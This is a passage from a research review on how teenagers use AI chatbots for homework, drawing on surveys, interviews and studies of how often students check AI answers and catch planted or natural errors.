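Of the users, 63% got answers in at least one of the last three ways, and 77% used AI for help without a direct answer. Those shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of users did both. They probably switch between the two depending on the subject, the deadline and the teacher, so the table doesn't divide teenagers into types.

The survey also doesn't measure how often students do each thing. A student who pasted in one worksheet answer last October and one who pastes every night both tick "use it as-is". The 25% figure is the share of users who do this at all. The share of homework that reaches teachers unaltered could be much lower, or higher in some classes.

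Rewording has the clearest link to voice. Nearly a third of users get an answer and then make it sound like themselves. That description could cover a student who rethinks each paragraph, one who swaps a few adjectives, or one who asks the chatbot to write like a 15-year-old. In the March census, one child told adults that you can "use multiple AIs to make it look handmade". That kind of rewriting has more to do with avoiding suspicion than with authorship.

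Common Sense Media treats students who correct AI answers as the best of the three groups, since checking an answer against what you know takes more thought than pasting it. But it still objects that the AI has reached an answer before the student starts to think. That objection holds for an essay question, where reaching an argument is most of the exercise. It is weaker for a list of French verbs, where a student who corrects a wrong ending is practising what the teacher set.

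Britain's National Literacy Trust, a charity that promotes reading and writing, asked young people about the same habits in 2025 and found that 48.9% add their own thoughts to what AI gives them, 42.8% check it and 25.1% just copy it. The share who just copy is almost identical to the American one. The surveys differ in wording and country, so the match may be partly luck, but two independent results of about a quarter are more credible than either would be alone.

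The type of help students get from AI changes with age. In RAND's data, high school students most often used it to brainstorm or to get a better explanation of an assignment (37%), while middle school students most often used it to look up facts (32%). Younger students know less, so those who rely on AI for facts may be the least able to notice its mistakes, although they may also ask easier questions.

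### How many check

No item in the May survey covers whether teenagers check AI answers against another source. The closest is fixing an answer "based on what I know", which students can do only when they already know something about the topic. A student who polished the wording of a chatbot's false claim that Franklin won a Nobel Prize, without correcting it, would still tick that item.

Another item, ticked by 43% of users, was finishing the work and then asking the AI whether it is correct. This takes little time, can catch a slip in algebra, and preserves the practice that the homework was for. But it relies on the AI's judgment, so a student could change a correct answer on a chatbot's advice. Common Sense Media regards the reliability of AI for this purpose as an open question, and it suggests that pressure over grades may explain why teenagers want everything double-checked.

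That leaves the National Literacy Trust's 42.8% as the most direct figure on checking. More than half of the young people did not claim to check, even though saying so is easy and makes a good impression. The true share who check a given piece of homework is probably below 42.8%.

Many teenagers think checking is important. Half of those in the May survey put fact checking and critical thinking among the three skills that will matter most in their adult lives, while 21% chose knowing how to use AI tools. If time is the obstacle, one would expect students to value checking and still skip it.

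Many students also doubt that they can check AI output well. In the 2025 survey of British pupils, 47% felt confident that they could identify accurate AI information, 32% said they could not tell whether AI content was true, and 21% were unsure. Tests in which teenagers had to find errors show that confidence is a poor guide to ability. Confidence still affects behaviour, because a student who expects to miss an error has little reason to look for it.

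Some teenagers may skip checks because they overrate the tool. In the March census, 42% of 9- to 17-year-olds believed that AI can tell true things from false ones, 35% correctly said that it cannot and 23% didn't know. Those who said they knew a lot about how AI works did hardly better, at 37% correct. The question is blunt, since a chatbot that searches the web gets most settled facts right and a teenager could reasonably call the statement roughly true. But the small difference between the self-described experts and everyone else is a reason to be cautious about any survey answer on confidence.

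Schools could teach teenagers to check AI output, but survey results differ widely on whether they do. In May, 26% of teenagers said a teacher had ever discussed in class how to tell whether information from AI is accurate or trustworthy. In March, 58% of those aged 13 and over said their school or a teacher had communicated with them about this that school year. The March figure is higher despite covering a shorter period, but its wording also included an email from the school or a page in a handbook. In addition, teenagers answered yes or no for each topic in March but ticked items on a list in May, and people tend to pass over items in a list that they would agree to if asked directly. The lower figure is probably closer to the share who have had a lesson in checking, since a policy document can mention accuracy without teaching students how to check it.

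In the 2025 survey, 48% of British pupils wanted teachers to explain how to judge whether AI content is trustworthy, and in 2026 only 15% said they had received enough guidance on AI.

The cost rule predicts that teenagers check more when more is at stake or when they know the subject better, but neither Common Sense Media nor Oxford University Press reports whether they do. A survey could test this by asking students how much one recent piece of homework counted and whether they looked anything up.

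### A writing task that most pupils did themselves

Besides the 3,100 pupils surveyed for Oxford University Press's 2026 report, about 700 pupils aged 13 to 18 took part in studies at their schools. According to Teacher magazine's *Research news*, they wrote a short paragraph on the impact generative AI was having on their education. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer and that they could use an AI tool however they liked, if they wanted to. Of those who had access to AI, 72% did not use it, and only 23% of those without access said they would have liked to.

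The pupils actually made this choice, so it is stronger evidence than a remembered habit. Several gave reasons to do with voice. One preferred the work to be their own "as AI doesn't know me as well as myself", and another thought AI would turn their opinion into something vague that they did not believe. Those who used AI said it organised their ideas or saved time and effort, and one admitted being "too lazy to write it out myself".

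However, the task was easy to do honestly. It was short and ungraded, it asked for an opinion that only the pupil had, and using a chatbot would have saved a few minutes at most. The result may not hold for a graded history essay that takes four hours. The topic, and the fact that researchers were collecting the answers, may also have made pupils more aware of how using AI would look. Still, the result suggests that teenagers can tell when their own voice matters, and that many keep it when doing so takes little effort. A teacher who wants pupils to write for themselves may get further with a short personal question than with a long general one.

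Pupils' stated preferences are consistent with this. Asked what helps them learn when they use AI, 44% chose a tool that suggests tasks to help them understand the subject, 41% chose one that asks questions leading them to the answer, and about one in five wanted the answer straight away. However, only 14% of the American teenagers who used AI for schoolwork in May had used a tutor such as Khanmigo. The two samples come from different countries, and many pupils have no access to such a tutor. But it is also easier to choose one in a questionnaire than to spend time answering its questions.

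### Who relies on it most

In nearly every survey, older teenagers use AI more than younger ones. In the March census, 12% of AI users aged 9 to 12 used it for schoolwork daily, compared with 24% of those aged 13 to 15 and 30% of those aged 16 and 17. Older students get more homework and face more important grades, so the time saved is worth more to them.

Students who struggle also use AI more often. Among AI users who find it hard to stay focused on school assignments, 56% used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of the others. The figures were 55% and 46% for finding maths hard to learn, and 53% and 46% for finding essays hard to write. The share of weekly users was 10 percentage points higher among children who find it hard to keep going at something challenging than among those who do not.

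Psychologists group several of these abilities under executive functions, the mental skills people use to plan, concentrate and finish tasks. In a 2024 study of two groups of Swedish adolescents, Klarin and colleagues found that those who had more difficulty with executive functions rated AI chatbots as more useful for schoolwork, especially for completing assignments. They found no clear link between chatbot use and grades. This suggests that chatbots may be most tempting to students who find it hardest to start a task, which would fit the cost rule.

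Neither study can show which came first. Weak concentration may lead students to use AI, or habitual AI use may give them less practice in concentrating. Something else, such as a heavy timetable, could cause both. The lack of a link with grades is also hard to interpret, because AI can raise homework marks while reducing what students know, and a grade that reflects both could stay the same.

The heaviest users show some sign of dependence. Of the children in the March census who used AI for schoolwork, 16% agreed that they find it difficult to start or complete homework when they cannot use AI, and 62% disagreed. Among those who used it for schoolwork every day, 28% agreed. Most users apparently think they could manage without AI, though probably few have had to try for long.

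Some students who use AI more intensively have good reasons to. American schools write formal support plans, such as Individualized Education Programs, for students with disabilities. In the May survey, 44% of teenagers with such a plan had set up or adjusted an AI tool for their own learning needs, for example to read text aloud or take notes, compared with 34% of those without one. For a student with dyslexia, having a chatbot read a chapter aloud may remove a difficulty that the homework was not meant to pose.

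Use differs less by social group than by age. Rates of any AI use in the March census were similar for boys and girls and across income levels. But among AI users aged 9 to 17, 55% of Latino and 53% of Black users used it for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 44% of White users, a difference the census does not explain.

### What they think it does to their learning

In the May survey, 66% of teenagers who use AI agreed that it helps them "understand my schoolwork, not just finish it faster", and 51% that it makes them more successful students. Yet 39% felt that they miss out on learning when they use it to complete assignments, and 38% said that they come up with fewer ideas of their own because AI is available. The phrase "not just finish it faster" implies that AI saves time, but Common Sense Media did not ask how much time teenagers save or what they do with it.

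Students' feeling that they understand something is weak evidence that they have learned it. A clear explanation from a chatbot could leave them as overconfident as the students who reread the material in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. The 39% who suspect they are missing something may be judging their learning more accurately, but they are also guessing.

RAND's respondents were more pessimistic. Between February and December 2025, the share concerned that AI use harms students' critical thinking rose from 48% to 68% in middle school and from 55% to 65% in high school. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs the panel, told Prothero that believing in the harm "isn't proof" of it. She worries that students use AI for what she calls first-draft thinking, which is deciding on a first step when faced with a blank page or an unsolved maths problem.

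Students who think AI harms critical thinking are somewhat less likely to use it. In RAND's full sample, which includes college students, 78% of non-users held this view, against 60% of users, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026). Still, most users shared the concern, and use and worry grew over the same months. Female students were more worried than male students (75% against 59%) but just as likely to use AI. This resembles the trade-off that teenagers described in interviews with Seo and colleagues, where doubts about a tool did not outweigh its immediate usefulness.

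RAND's students may also have been more worried than Common Sense Media's because they had different people in mind. Common Sense Media's statements in May were about "me" and "my schoolwork", while RAND asked about harm to critical thinking more generally. People often expect a technology to be worse for others than for themselves, and Pew found this pattern with AI. While 15% of teenagers thought AI would have a negative effect on their own lives over the next 20 years, 26% expected a negative effect on society. Of those who expected a negative effect on society, 34% mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking or creativity, and about one in ten mentioned misinformation. Teenagers who worry about AI seem to worry more about losing practice at thinking for themselves than about getting wrong answers.

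### Rules, blocked tools and parents

Many teenagers do not know whether their school allows the way they use AI. In the May survey, 33% said their school allows AI and they understand the rules, 23% said their school bans it, and 9% said it has no rules that they know of. The other 35% were unsure, had heard of rules without knowing what they were, or did not understand them. In RAND's survey, a third of middle and high school students said their school had a rule on using AI for homework. The rest said there was no rule, that they didn't know, or that it depended on the teacher.

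Rules that depend on the teacher are more common in high school, where a student may have six or seven teachers in a week. In May, 52% of teenagers said most of their teachers had similar rules, and 28% said the rules varied a lot. A student who is allowed to brainstorm with ChatGPT in history but not in English has to remember which class allows it, and may find it safest not to mention using it in either. High school students are also more likely to think their teachers check for AI, and 64% worry about being accused of cheating, rightly or wrongly.

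Students define cheating narrowly. Among British pupils in 2026, 44% thought it was cheating to have AI complete all of their homework, 31% thought so if they then read it through and made changes, and 19% thought it was cheating to ask an AI tool about something they did not understand. So some pupils believe that going over an AI answer makes it acceptable, which gives them a reason to reword or correct it even when no teacher would notice. In RAND's full sample, 45% counted getting homework answers from AI as cheating, a larger share than for any other use.

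Some students get round schools' blocks on AI tools. In May, 44% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had met a block on their school's network or on a device from school. Of these, 59% then used a phone or laptop of their own, so about a quarter of all the users had got round a block. We don't know from this question what the other 41% did, and some may have done the work without AI. Schools also don't consistently keep AI out, as 44% in the March census said they used it on a school computer or tablet.

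Students seem to use AI more when they have permission. RAND found heavier use among students who were not worried about critical thinking and whose schools allowed AI. In Britain, 34% used AI for homework when a teacher suggested it, compared with 13% when their friends did. Friends may have more influence than the 13% figure indicates, because few teenagers like to think that they copy their friends.

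Parents underestimate how many teenagers use chatbots. In Pew's survey, 64% of teenagers said they used them, but only about half of parents said their child did. In March, 57% of children aged 13 to 17 told Common Sense Media that a parent or guardian had talked with them about using AI safely. Even among children who use AI every day, 34% had never had such a talk. Safety covers more than homework, so the share whose parents have discussed checking an answer or writing in their own words is probably smaller.

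### What teenagers cannot or will not report

Teenagers describe their classmates as less honest than themselves. In Pew's survey, 59% thought that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, and about a third thought that it happened extremely or very often. In 2025, 48% of the British pupils suspected that their peers were secretly using AI to complete schoolwork. These suspicions can't establish a rate of cheating, because one classmate who boasts about it can convince thirty others that it is common. But they give some reason to think that students underreport their own pasting. Pew's teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork were especially likely (76%) to think that cheating happened regularly. They may know more about it or may be judging others by themselves.

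Some inaccurate survey answers are honest mistakes. A student who asked the chatbot "are you sure?" may believe that she checked the answer, and one who changed the wording of every sentence may believe that she wrote it. Students may also use AI without noticing. Three-quarters of the children in the March census had seen AI summaries in search results, and a student who copies a date from one may think of it as googling and so not report it when asked about "AI tools".

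The surveys also miss some of the students whose answers would be most useful. Pew and the March census reached teenagers through parents who belonged to a research panel, and the teenagers may have been careful about what they admitted as a result. For the May survey, NORC drew 682 teenagers from a panel that it recruits at random, with a cumulative response rate of 11.7%, and the other 335 from an online panel of volunteers. The response rate for the March census was about 4%. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population in age, sex, region, parents' education and other characteristics. They could not weight for conscientiousness, and teenagers who complete an optional questionnaire may also be more likely than their classmates to do their homework themselves.

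## How teenagers explain their choices in interviews

Nearly a third of the American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork told Common Sense Media that they get an answer and rewrite it to sound like them. We can't tell from a survey answer why they do this or whether they look for mistakes as they rewrite, but interviewers can ask. Some of the teenagers they have interviewed put off checking, others check routinely, and others see no reason to check.

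Seo and colleagues based their term "convenient critical deferment" on interviews they held in March and April 2025 with Korean immigrant families around New York. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and was in Korean or English, whichever the person preferred. The teenagers were all in high school, and the parents all had degrees, including four with doctorates.

### Using the answer now and judging it later

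Seo and colleagues see postponing judgement as a deliberate strategy. They reject the assumption that a student who doesn't question an AI's answer must lack the skill to do so. They expect teenagers to postpone judgement mainly when time is short, when they have difficulty with language, or when little depends on the work.

The interviews support the first of these circumstances best. Three of the teenagers praised AI for its speed, and one of them, a girl, added that she knows "it's not perfect".

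Language also affects teenagers' choices, though less directly. One boy found the wording of teachers' questions confusing and used AI to work out what the teachers were asking. A girl asked ChatGPT because her parents and teachers were busy or didn't understand the problem. A student with nobody to ask also needs longer to check an answer. But most of the teenagers avoided using AI in Korean because the answers were sometimes odd, so they had judged the tool before using it instead of deferring to it.

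There is less evidence about low-stakes work. On this point, Seo and colleagues rely on earlier research, including an interview study of college students. None of the teenagers they quote describes treating a minor task differently from an important one.

The teenagers do describe a second stage, in which they review the AI's answer. One girl said, "I go over the result before I submit anything". Another girl, who knows AI isn't perfect, usually checks with someone or rewrites parts, and makes sure the text "sounds like me". A boy looks everything over and changes it to match his style.

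### Parents who ask questions

Seo and colleagues use the term "interpretive gatekeeping" for the parents' side of this. The parents mostly let their children use AI but tried to influence how the children understood it. They judged the tools by their own values, by what they expected of an education and by how well the tools handled Korean. One father worried that AI leads children "to skip the effort of learning". None of the families described setting rules together.

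In one family, the researchers interviewed both parents and the daughter. The father had told her about ChatGPT and tells her to check whether its answers are right. The mother said they don't particularly provide AI tools at home and her daughter uses materials from school. She tells her daughter not to take everything at face value. The daughter said she uses AI "all the time" and her mother's questions make her think. "Sometimes I just want to finish, but her questions actually help," she said.

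This is the clearest case of deferment in the study. The girl questioned the answer when somebody prompted her, but left alone she might have stopped once she had finished the task. A boy described something similar. When his mother asks him to look something up in English, she tells him to slow down and explain why the AI gives that answer. The three short questions in Ren's experiment had a similar effect on undergraduates, which suggests that people can often judge an answer but need a reason to do so.

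Another mother went further and, when her daughter showed her an essay generated with AI, made her rewrite parts of it and add her own thoughts. The daughter, interviewed separately, said AI is "just a tool" and you still have to do the thinking. Both accounts may be true, since the girl may have meant the essay as a first draft. But this is the only place in the study where someone else describes a teenager's AI text, and the daughter added her own thoughts after her mother stepped in.

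Many teenagers have no such parent. In the European interviews described below, fewer teenagers mentioned learning about AI from their parents than from classmates or siblings, and some said their parents knew less about it than they did.

### Postponed checks and ordinary checks

Four of the ten teenagers in New York describe something like reading a chatbot's paragraph, looking up the dates an hour later and handing in the essay the next morning. Calling this deferment makes ordinary checking sound like a special strategy, since any check of an AI answer has to come after the answer.

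The term is more useful for a student who accepts the false claim that Rosalind Franklin won a Nobel Prize, means to look it up after finishing the draft, and then runs out of time. She did postpone her judgement, but her teacher receives the same essay as from a student who never intended to check. Seo and colleagues maintain that critique is "delayed, not discarded", but to show that, they would need to know how often students do the delayed check, and nobody watched the teenagers work. If the term covers both students who check later and students who never get round to it, it fits almost any behaviour.

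It suggests a test. If a reminder makes checking easy, students who are deferring should check more, while students who trust the AI completely should ignore the reminder. The two mothers' questions are a small, informal version of that test, and they seem to have worked.

The girl who usually checks with someone or rewrites parts treats the two as alternatives. If she doesn't know the subject, though, only asking someone else is likely to catch an error.

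The sample probably makes teenagers look more careful than they are. Seo and colleagues recruited through Korean churches, language schools, community organisations and online forums, and then through people participants suggested. Children from families that volunteer for a study of AI, and whose highly educated parents warn them about it, may well know they are supposed to check its answers. Parents and children are also not always clearly matched. Five of the teenagers had no parent in the study, and two parents refer to a child of a different sex from the one listed beside them in the table. Those parents may have had another child in mind, or the table may contain mistakes. The two families with daughters described above don't have this problem.

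### Teenagers who do not check

EU Kids Online (2026), a network of researchers who study children's lives online, carried out a larger study. Between November 2024 and July 2025, its teams interviewed 244 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 15 European countries, all of whom had used generative AI at least occasionally. Many used it much as the New York teenagers did, for explanations and ideas. Others described handing work over to it completely, without working on it afterwards.

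Eliška, a 16-year-old in the Czech Republic, began using a chatbot when she had no time to finish a report. Classmates sent her theirs, and she had the chatbot reword the text so she could paste it into Word. Later she had it produce the Word document itself, which she sent off unchanged. Her case only partly fits Denise Pope's point that students are replacing one shortcut with another, because she still copied her classmates' work, and the chatbot made the copying harder to spot.

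Franz, a 14-year-old in Austria, called himself a little lazy. He knew that using AI for homework was against the rules, but it saved time and his teachers didn't detect it. Markus, a 15-year-old in Norway, handed in AI text that he hadn't really reworded, and his teacher praised him for using his own words. A student who gets such feedback learns that the marks at risk, L in the cost rule, are close to zero.

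The New York interviews lack evidence on low-stakes work, but Tommaso, a 16-year-old in Italy, says he and his classmates ask ChatGPT to do reports that they "don't even give much importance to". The cost rule predicts this, though he may also be less willing to admit doing the same with work that matters.

Most of those interviewed thought AI was generally trustworthy and reliable. Magdalena, a 17-year-old in Austria, said that "ChatGPT always provides correct answers". A 17-year-old in Latvia trusted AI more than Wikipedia because she believed it tries to verify its information. These students have no doubts to postpone, so "deferment" is the wrong word for them. In the cost rule, they treat p, the chance of an error that matters, as about zero.

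Some students began checking AI's answers after they happened to catch a mistake. Sam, a 14-year-old in Britain, now double-checks because of trouble with a maths answer, and thinks he would otherwise have kept trusting the tool. Giulia, a 16-year-old in Italy, asked ChatGPT to solve an exercise while studying for a maths test. Its reasoning was right but its arithmetic was wrong, and it repeated the mistake when she told it the answer should be something else. She evidently had another answer to compare it with. Several others mentioned errors in maths or technical subjects, where a wrong result is easier to see. A student who uses AI mainly for history essays may never notice a mistake, even if her essays contain as many errors.

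Some of the time AI saves is time students used to spend checking information. Maya, a 17-year-old in Austria, was pleased that a chatbot had gathered the material for a presentation, because otherwise she would have had to visit five websites and compare what they said. Other teenagers preferred AI to search engines for the same reason. Comparing websites is slow, but it is how students find out that one of the sites is wrong. These teenagers would not have called it checking, so they may not notice that they have stopped doing it.

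Language is a problem in Europe too. Many teenagers found that AI made more errors in their own language and switched to English. Nils, a 17-year-old in Estonia, usually starts in Estonian and asks again in English if the answer isn't what he expected. A 14-year-old Czech boy said that his English isn't good enough yet, so he mostly uses Czech, which gives him less reliable answers and makes it harder to check them against answers in English.

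A final group already disapproved of AI but used it anyway. Alma, a 17-year-old in Italy, would ban it. She said that it kills her creativity and that she is "tempted to use it out of convenience". Anna, a 15-year-old Austrian, always feels bad when she uses it because she hasn't done the work herself. Temptation describes Alma's choice better than deferment does, since she disapproved of AI before she opened the chatbot. Other teenagers with similar views had acted on them. Sara, a 13-year-old in Italy, reasoned that if she did everything with ChatGPT she would end up with gaps, and "I'm the one who has to take the tests".

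### Where teenagers draw the line

Across these studies, teenagers distinguish between AI that helps with the work and AI that does it. Enrico, a 13-year-old in Italy who used ChatGPT less after a teacher caught him, said, "ChatGPT doesn't help you. ChatGPT does it for you". When Jake Chanenson and colleagues at the University of Chicago interviewed 18 American high school students, one contrasted asking for help with being handed the answer. Another said an answer shouldn't count if you can't explain how you got it, though she would allow ChatGPT for someone who had really tried and kept getting stuck in the same place.

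Her test comes close to a test of authorship, and a student who only rewords a chatbot's essay on Franklin would fail it. But a student could pass by reading the chatbot's argument carefully enough to explain it. That student would learn something about Franklin but get no practice in building an argument. The test works better for maths, where explaining each step takes most of the skill that the exercise is meant to teach.

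Teenagers and adults disagree most about the beginning of a task. One of the New York boys thinks AI should do only the tedious parts, but he also lets it "make a foundation" for him to build on. Valeria, a 17-year-old in Italy, used to be slow at starting projects, and says ChatGPT helps her reach the same result in fewer hours. Both count getting a first idea as help, but Heather Schwartz of RAND worries about AI doing this first-draft thinking. Valeria's claim is hard to test because there is no version of the project made without AI to compare. Even if the result is the same, she may get less practice.

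Teenagers also draw the line when no researcher has asked them to. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, studied posts from January 2023 to July 2026 on r/teenagers, a Reddit forum for teenagers. A keyword search found 12,324 posts that seemed to be about AI. Language models proposed themes from a sample of 600 posts, researchers reviewed the themes, and a model then sorted the posts. It found a theme for 11,083 of them, and 1,330 of those (12%) were mainly about schoolwork. Nobody can verify the posters' ages, and people who post on a forum aren't representative of teenagers.

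Some posters described using AI to correct their language or help with calculations. Others objected to classmates who had it complete whole assignments, and one complained of "stressing because I actually am trying" while everyone else in the class used AI. Posters judged art similarly. One accepted AI for references or effects but not for making a whole picture "with no effort". They seem to care about effort at least as much as learning.

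Some teenagers resent teachers who use AI. Zhu quotes a poster who told a teacher to "MAKE THE ASSIGNMENT URSELF". Others complained about errors in AI-made materials, and one had been accused of using AI because of an em dash in an essay. Teachers don't write worksheets for practice, so the students' complaint is about fairness: a teacher who asks for effort should put some in. If the worksheet has mistakes, the teacher has also skipped the check that students are told to make. A student who thinks a worksheet took a minute to make may see little reason to spend an hour on it, though Zhu doesn't measure whether teachers' use of AI changes what students do.

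Pressure can change which uses of AI students consider acceptable. Gupta and Mehta, two high school students in Massachusetts, led a team of fellow students who interviewed 24 secondary students for a study published in 2025. Few simply accepted or rejected ChatGPT. Their judgments depended on what they valued, such as grades, learning, efficiency or ethics, and on what parents, classmates and teachers expected. Similar pressures appear in an EU Kids Online survey, which asked children in six countries who had used generative AI in the past month why they had done so. The share who wanted to save time rose from 25% at ages 11 and 12 to 51% at 15 and 16, and the share who wanted a better grade rose from 15% to 31%. Older students may know better which uses are unacceptable and have more reason to use AI in those ways anyway.

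### How far to believe them

Teenagers' statements deserve less trust when they flatter the speaker. Eliška gained nothing by admitting that she sent off a report she hadn't written, so her account is good evidence that this happens. "I always check" is much weaker evidence, because it is what a sensible student is supposed to tell an adult researcher. The New York study contains many more flattering statements than the European one, which may be due to recruitment, the way the interviewers asked, or a real difference between the families.

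Interviews can't show how common any of this is. EU Kids Online reports that most of the teenagers it interviewed found AI reliable, but it gives no count and left out teenagers who never use AI. In New York, four of ten student volunteers were careful, but that doesn't mean 40% of teenagers are. Interviews are better for finding reasons that a questionnaire would miss. Few survey writers would think to include an option for Maya's situation, which is roughly that she used to check until checking became the work AI saved her from doing.

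The distinction between help and delegation is among the better supported findings because it appears both in interviews with adult researchers and in unprompted forum posts, which have different weaknesses. Teenagers may want to impress an interviewer, while forums attract more complaints than accounts of ordinary homework. But teenagers who agree on where the line is don't always keep to it, as Franz shows.

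Researchers can get a better idea of what students actually did by asking to see their work. No such study of teenagers is available, but *It's OK Because* (2026) describes an attempt with 20 American undergraduates who used AI for writing. The researchers compared the interviews with course rules and submitted assignments, but not every student supplied them. Even a full set of essays would reveal little about whether students checked what the AI wrote, because a date looks the same on the page whether or not the student looked it up.

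## Whether teenagers notice when the AI is wrong

How many errors a student could catch depends first on how many the AI makes. Current tools do well on questions with a settled answer and worse on questions that involve recent topics, are oddly worded or are based on a mistake.

### What there is to find

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested Google's search features between May and July 2026, using accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. On questions with a known answer, such as who holds an office or a sports record, AI Mode was right 90% to 100% of the time and AI Overview 85% to 90%. In history, 92% of answers were at least adequate, meaning they had most of the main points and no serious distortion. On news stories a few days old, both features were fully accurate only about 75% of the time. Errors are therefore a bigger concern for a student preparing a civics presentation on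 last week's court ruling than for one writing about the causes of the First World War.

AI Mode completed every homework assignment, but the report counted any answer that was ready to hand in, whether or not it was right. Google disputes the method, and its spokesman told Education Week (2026) that the report used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries". This objection is somewhat convincing for the institute's trick questions, but less so for ordinary maths problem sets and essay prompts.

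Published error rates for AI in maths and science go out of date quickly. In *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o got up to 40% of the questions on a physics concept test wrong, but OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Giving accurate feedback on a student's work may be harder than solving the problem. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a language model's feedback on a mock university statistics exam and found it free of errors on only 13 of the 38 tasks. Sometimes the model rejected a correct answer, and sometimes it explained a concept wrongly. These errors matter because many teenagers ask a chatbot to check their finished homework.

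The remaining errors differ in how easy they are to find. An invented source is among the easiest, since a student can search for the title. In a university chemistry class, 47% of 456 AI-generated citations had at least one fabricated element, according to the University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It*. Most of the fabricated elements were small, such as a wrong year or volume number, so the article itself might exist.

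Some wrong answers would be correct for a different question. When testers asked who topped Billboard's Artist 100 chart, AI Overview named the singer of the top song on another chart. A student who knows little about the subject has no reason to notice the error.

Errors can also start with a false assumption in the student's question. When the institute asked about events that had never happened, AI Mode corrected the mistake about 80% of the time and AI Overview about half the time. Asked what was in the Kids Online Safety Act when it became law, AI Overview listed its provisions, even though the bill had not been signed into law. Rosalind Franklin never won a Nobel Prize, but a student who asks why hers came so late could get an answer that confirms the mistake.

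A wrong step is hardest to notice when the final answer is right. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so checking the answer in the back of the textbook won't reveal the mistake. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a study of university students, also found that students caught made-up references and false facts in subjects they knew but missed flawed reasoning in unfamiliar ones.

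### From provisional trust to rebuilding the answer

Zhou (2026), in *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, gives the most detailed account of how school students judge AI answers in one subject, science. Between April and June 2025, Zhou interviewed 21 students aged 15 to 18 at two schools in a city in southwest China. All had used generative AI for science for at least three months. Zhou first drafted questions about whether students trusted the AI, but in the final version asked them to describe a recent piece of science work, what they first thought of the AI's response and what they did next. This approach makes it harder for students to give the answer a teacher would like.

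The students usually began with a quick question and provisionally trusted a reply that sounded fluent and authoritative. They then judged it mainly by checking whether it agreed with itself and by comparing it with something else. Over time they also learned where the tools tended to fail. Depending on what they concluded, they reworded the question, kept some parts and rebuilt the rest (Zhou calls this rebuilding "critical reconstruction"), or gave up on AI for that task. How far a student went depended on the task, what she already knew, how much time she had and what her teachers expected.

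Looking for contradictions in an AI's answer takes almost no time, which probably makes it attractive late in the evening, but a false answer can be consistent. An essay in which Rosalind Franklin wins the Nobel Prize in 1962 and gives a speech in Stockholm does not contradict itself. Only a check against another source would reveal that she had died four years earlier.

Zhou's students could describe only the mistakes they had noticed. A student who accepted ten wrong explanations and caught one could tell the interviewer about only that one. The interviews show that some teenagers know how to test an answer, but not how often they catch a wrong one.

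### When researchers put errors in front of pupils

Sivenas (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, showed teenagers the AI's errors. The 109 participants, all aged 16, attended three high schools near Athens, and only 34 had used generative AI before. Over three days they used ChatGPT-5 to summarise documents, write quizzes and explain hard topics. Sivenas showed them questions that ChatGPT-5 was known to get wrong, then had them ask it those questions and look up the right answers. Finally, they searched for errors on a topic of their choice, but Sivenas doesn't report how many they found.

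The lesson did change what students said they would do. Of the 36 who gave interviews, 29 now preferred to ask about things they already knew something about, so that they could spot mistakes. Sivenas calls this "epistemic safeguarding". It is sensible, but it rules out much of what teenagers want AI for, which is help with things they don't understand. The other seven still expected to learn new things from ChatGPT without questioning it, only a day or so after seeing it make things up. Nine students said checking could take a lot of time.

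*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) studied 115 learners in the United States, aged 8 to 18, who built and tested their own chatbots. Whenever a student's instructions to the chatbot were vague or muddled, the software secretly rewrote its reply so that it still read well but was false. Students noted the errors they saw in each other's chatbots, but the study did not set out to measure how many they caught. The design may also have misled students, because the errors stopped when their instructions improved. In ordinary use, a clearly worded question can still get a false answer.

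The chatbots that students designed suggest what they see as signs of reliability. Students could set how confident their chatbot sounded on a scale from 1 to 3. Those aged 10 to 13 chose 2.62 on average, and those aged 14 to 18 chose 2.29. The older group also made their chatbots more open about their limits. But they built only 17 chatbots, in an online course instead of a summer camp, so age may not fully explain the differences. Ten of the 34 hobby chatbots from the younger group gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One student called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do", although one was designed to give wrong answers. If some 12-year-olds understand trust this way, they might consider a chatbot that reliably finishes their homework trustworthy, whatever the quality of its answers.

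### How many errors people catch

The studies that give a detection rate are of university students and adults, and the lowest rate comes from the setting most like ordinary homework. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes how it worked. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could use the chatbot, an online textbook and a search engine while solving practice problems. Each reply had a button under it for reporting a problem, and participants earned a small bonus for reporting.

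Participants reported a given error about 15% of the time. Some may have noticed an error but not bothered to press the button to report it. But participants who encountered errors got only 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who encountered none, so many must have believed what they read.

People did much better when they knew there were errors to find. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave 639 Chinese undergraduates an AI-written report of about 1,200 words containing 12 planted errors. Four were invented or misused citations, four were logical fallacies, and four were conclusions the evidence did not support. Students had to mark and explain each error, and on average they caught 54%. The researchers had tried the errors out beforehand and aimed for types that between 20% and 80% of students would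 catch, so this figure partly reflects the test's design and does not show how many naturally occurring errors students would find.

*VArsity* (2025) asked thirty American students of power engineering to look for mistakes in a solution by ChatGPT o1, an older model. The solution contained three, none of them planted. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. In total, the students found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%. One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer and then did not know how to go on. Doing the work yourself is usually the best check, but it fails when you and the AI make the same mistake.

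| Study | Who took part | What they had to do | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 177 college students and adult learners | Solve statistics problems with a chatbot and report anything wrong | about 15% |
| Ren | 114 undergraduates | Answer short problems with ChatGPT's advice | 38% of wrong advice not followed |
| Ren | 114 undergraduates | The same, after three questions about the advice | 60% of wrong advice not followed |
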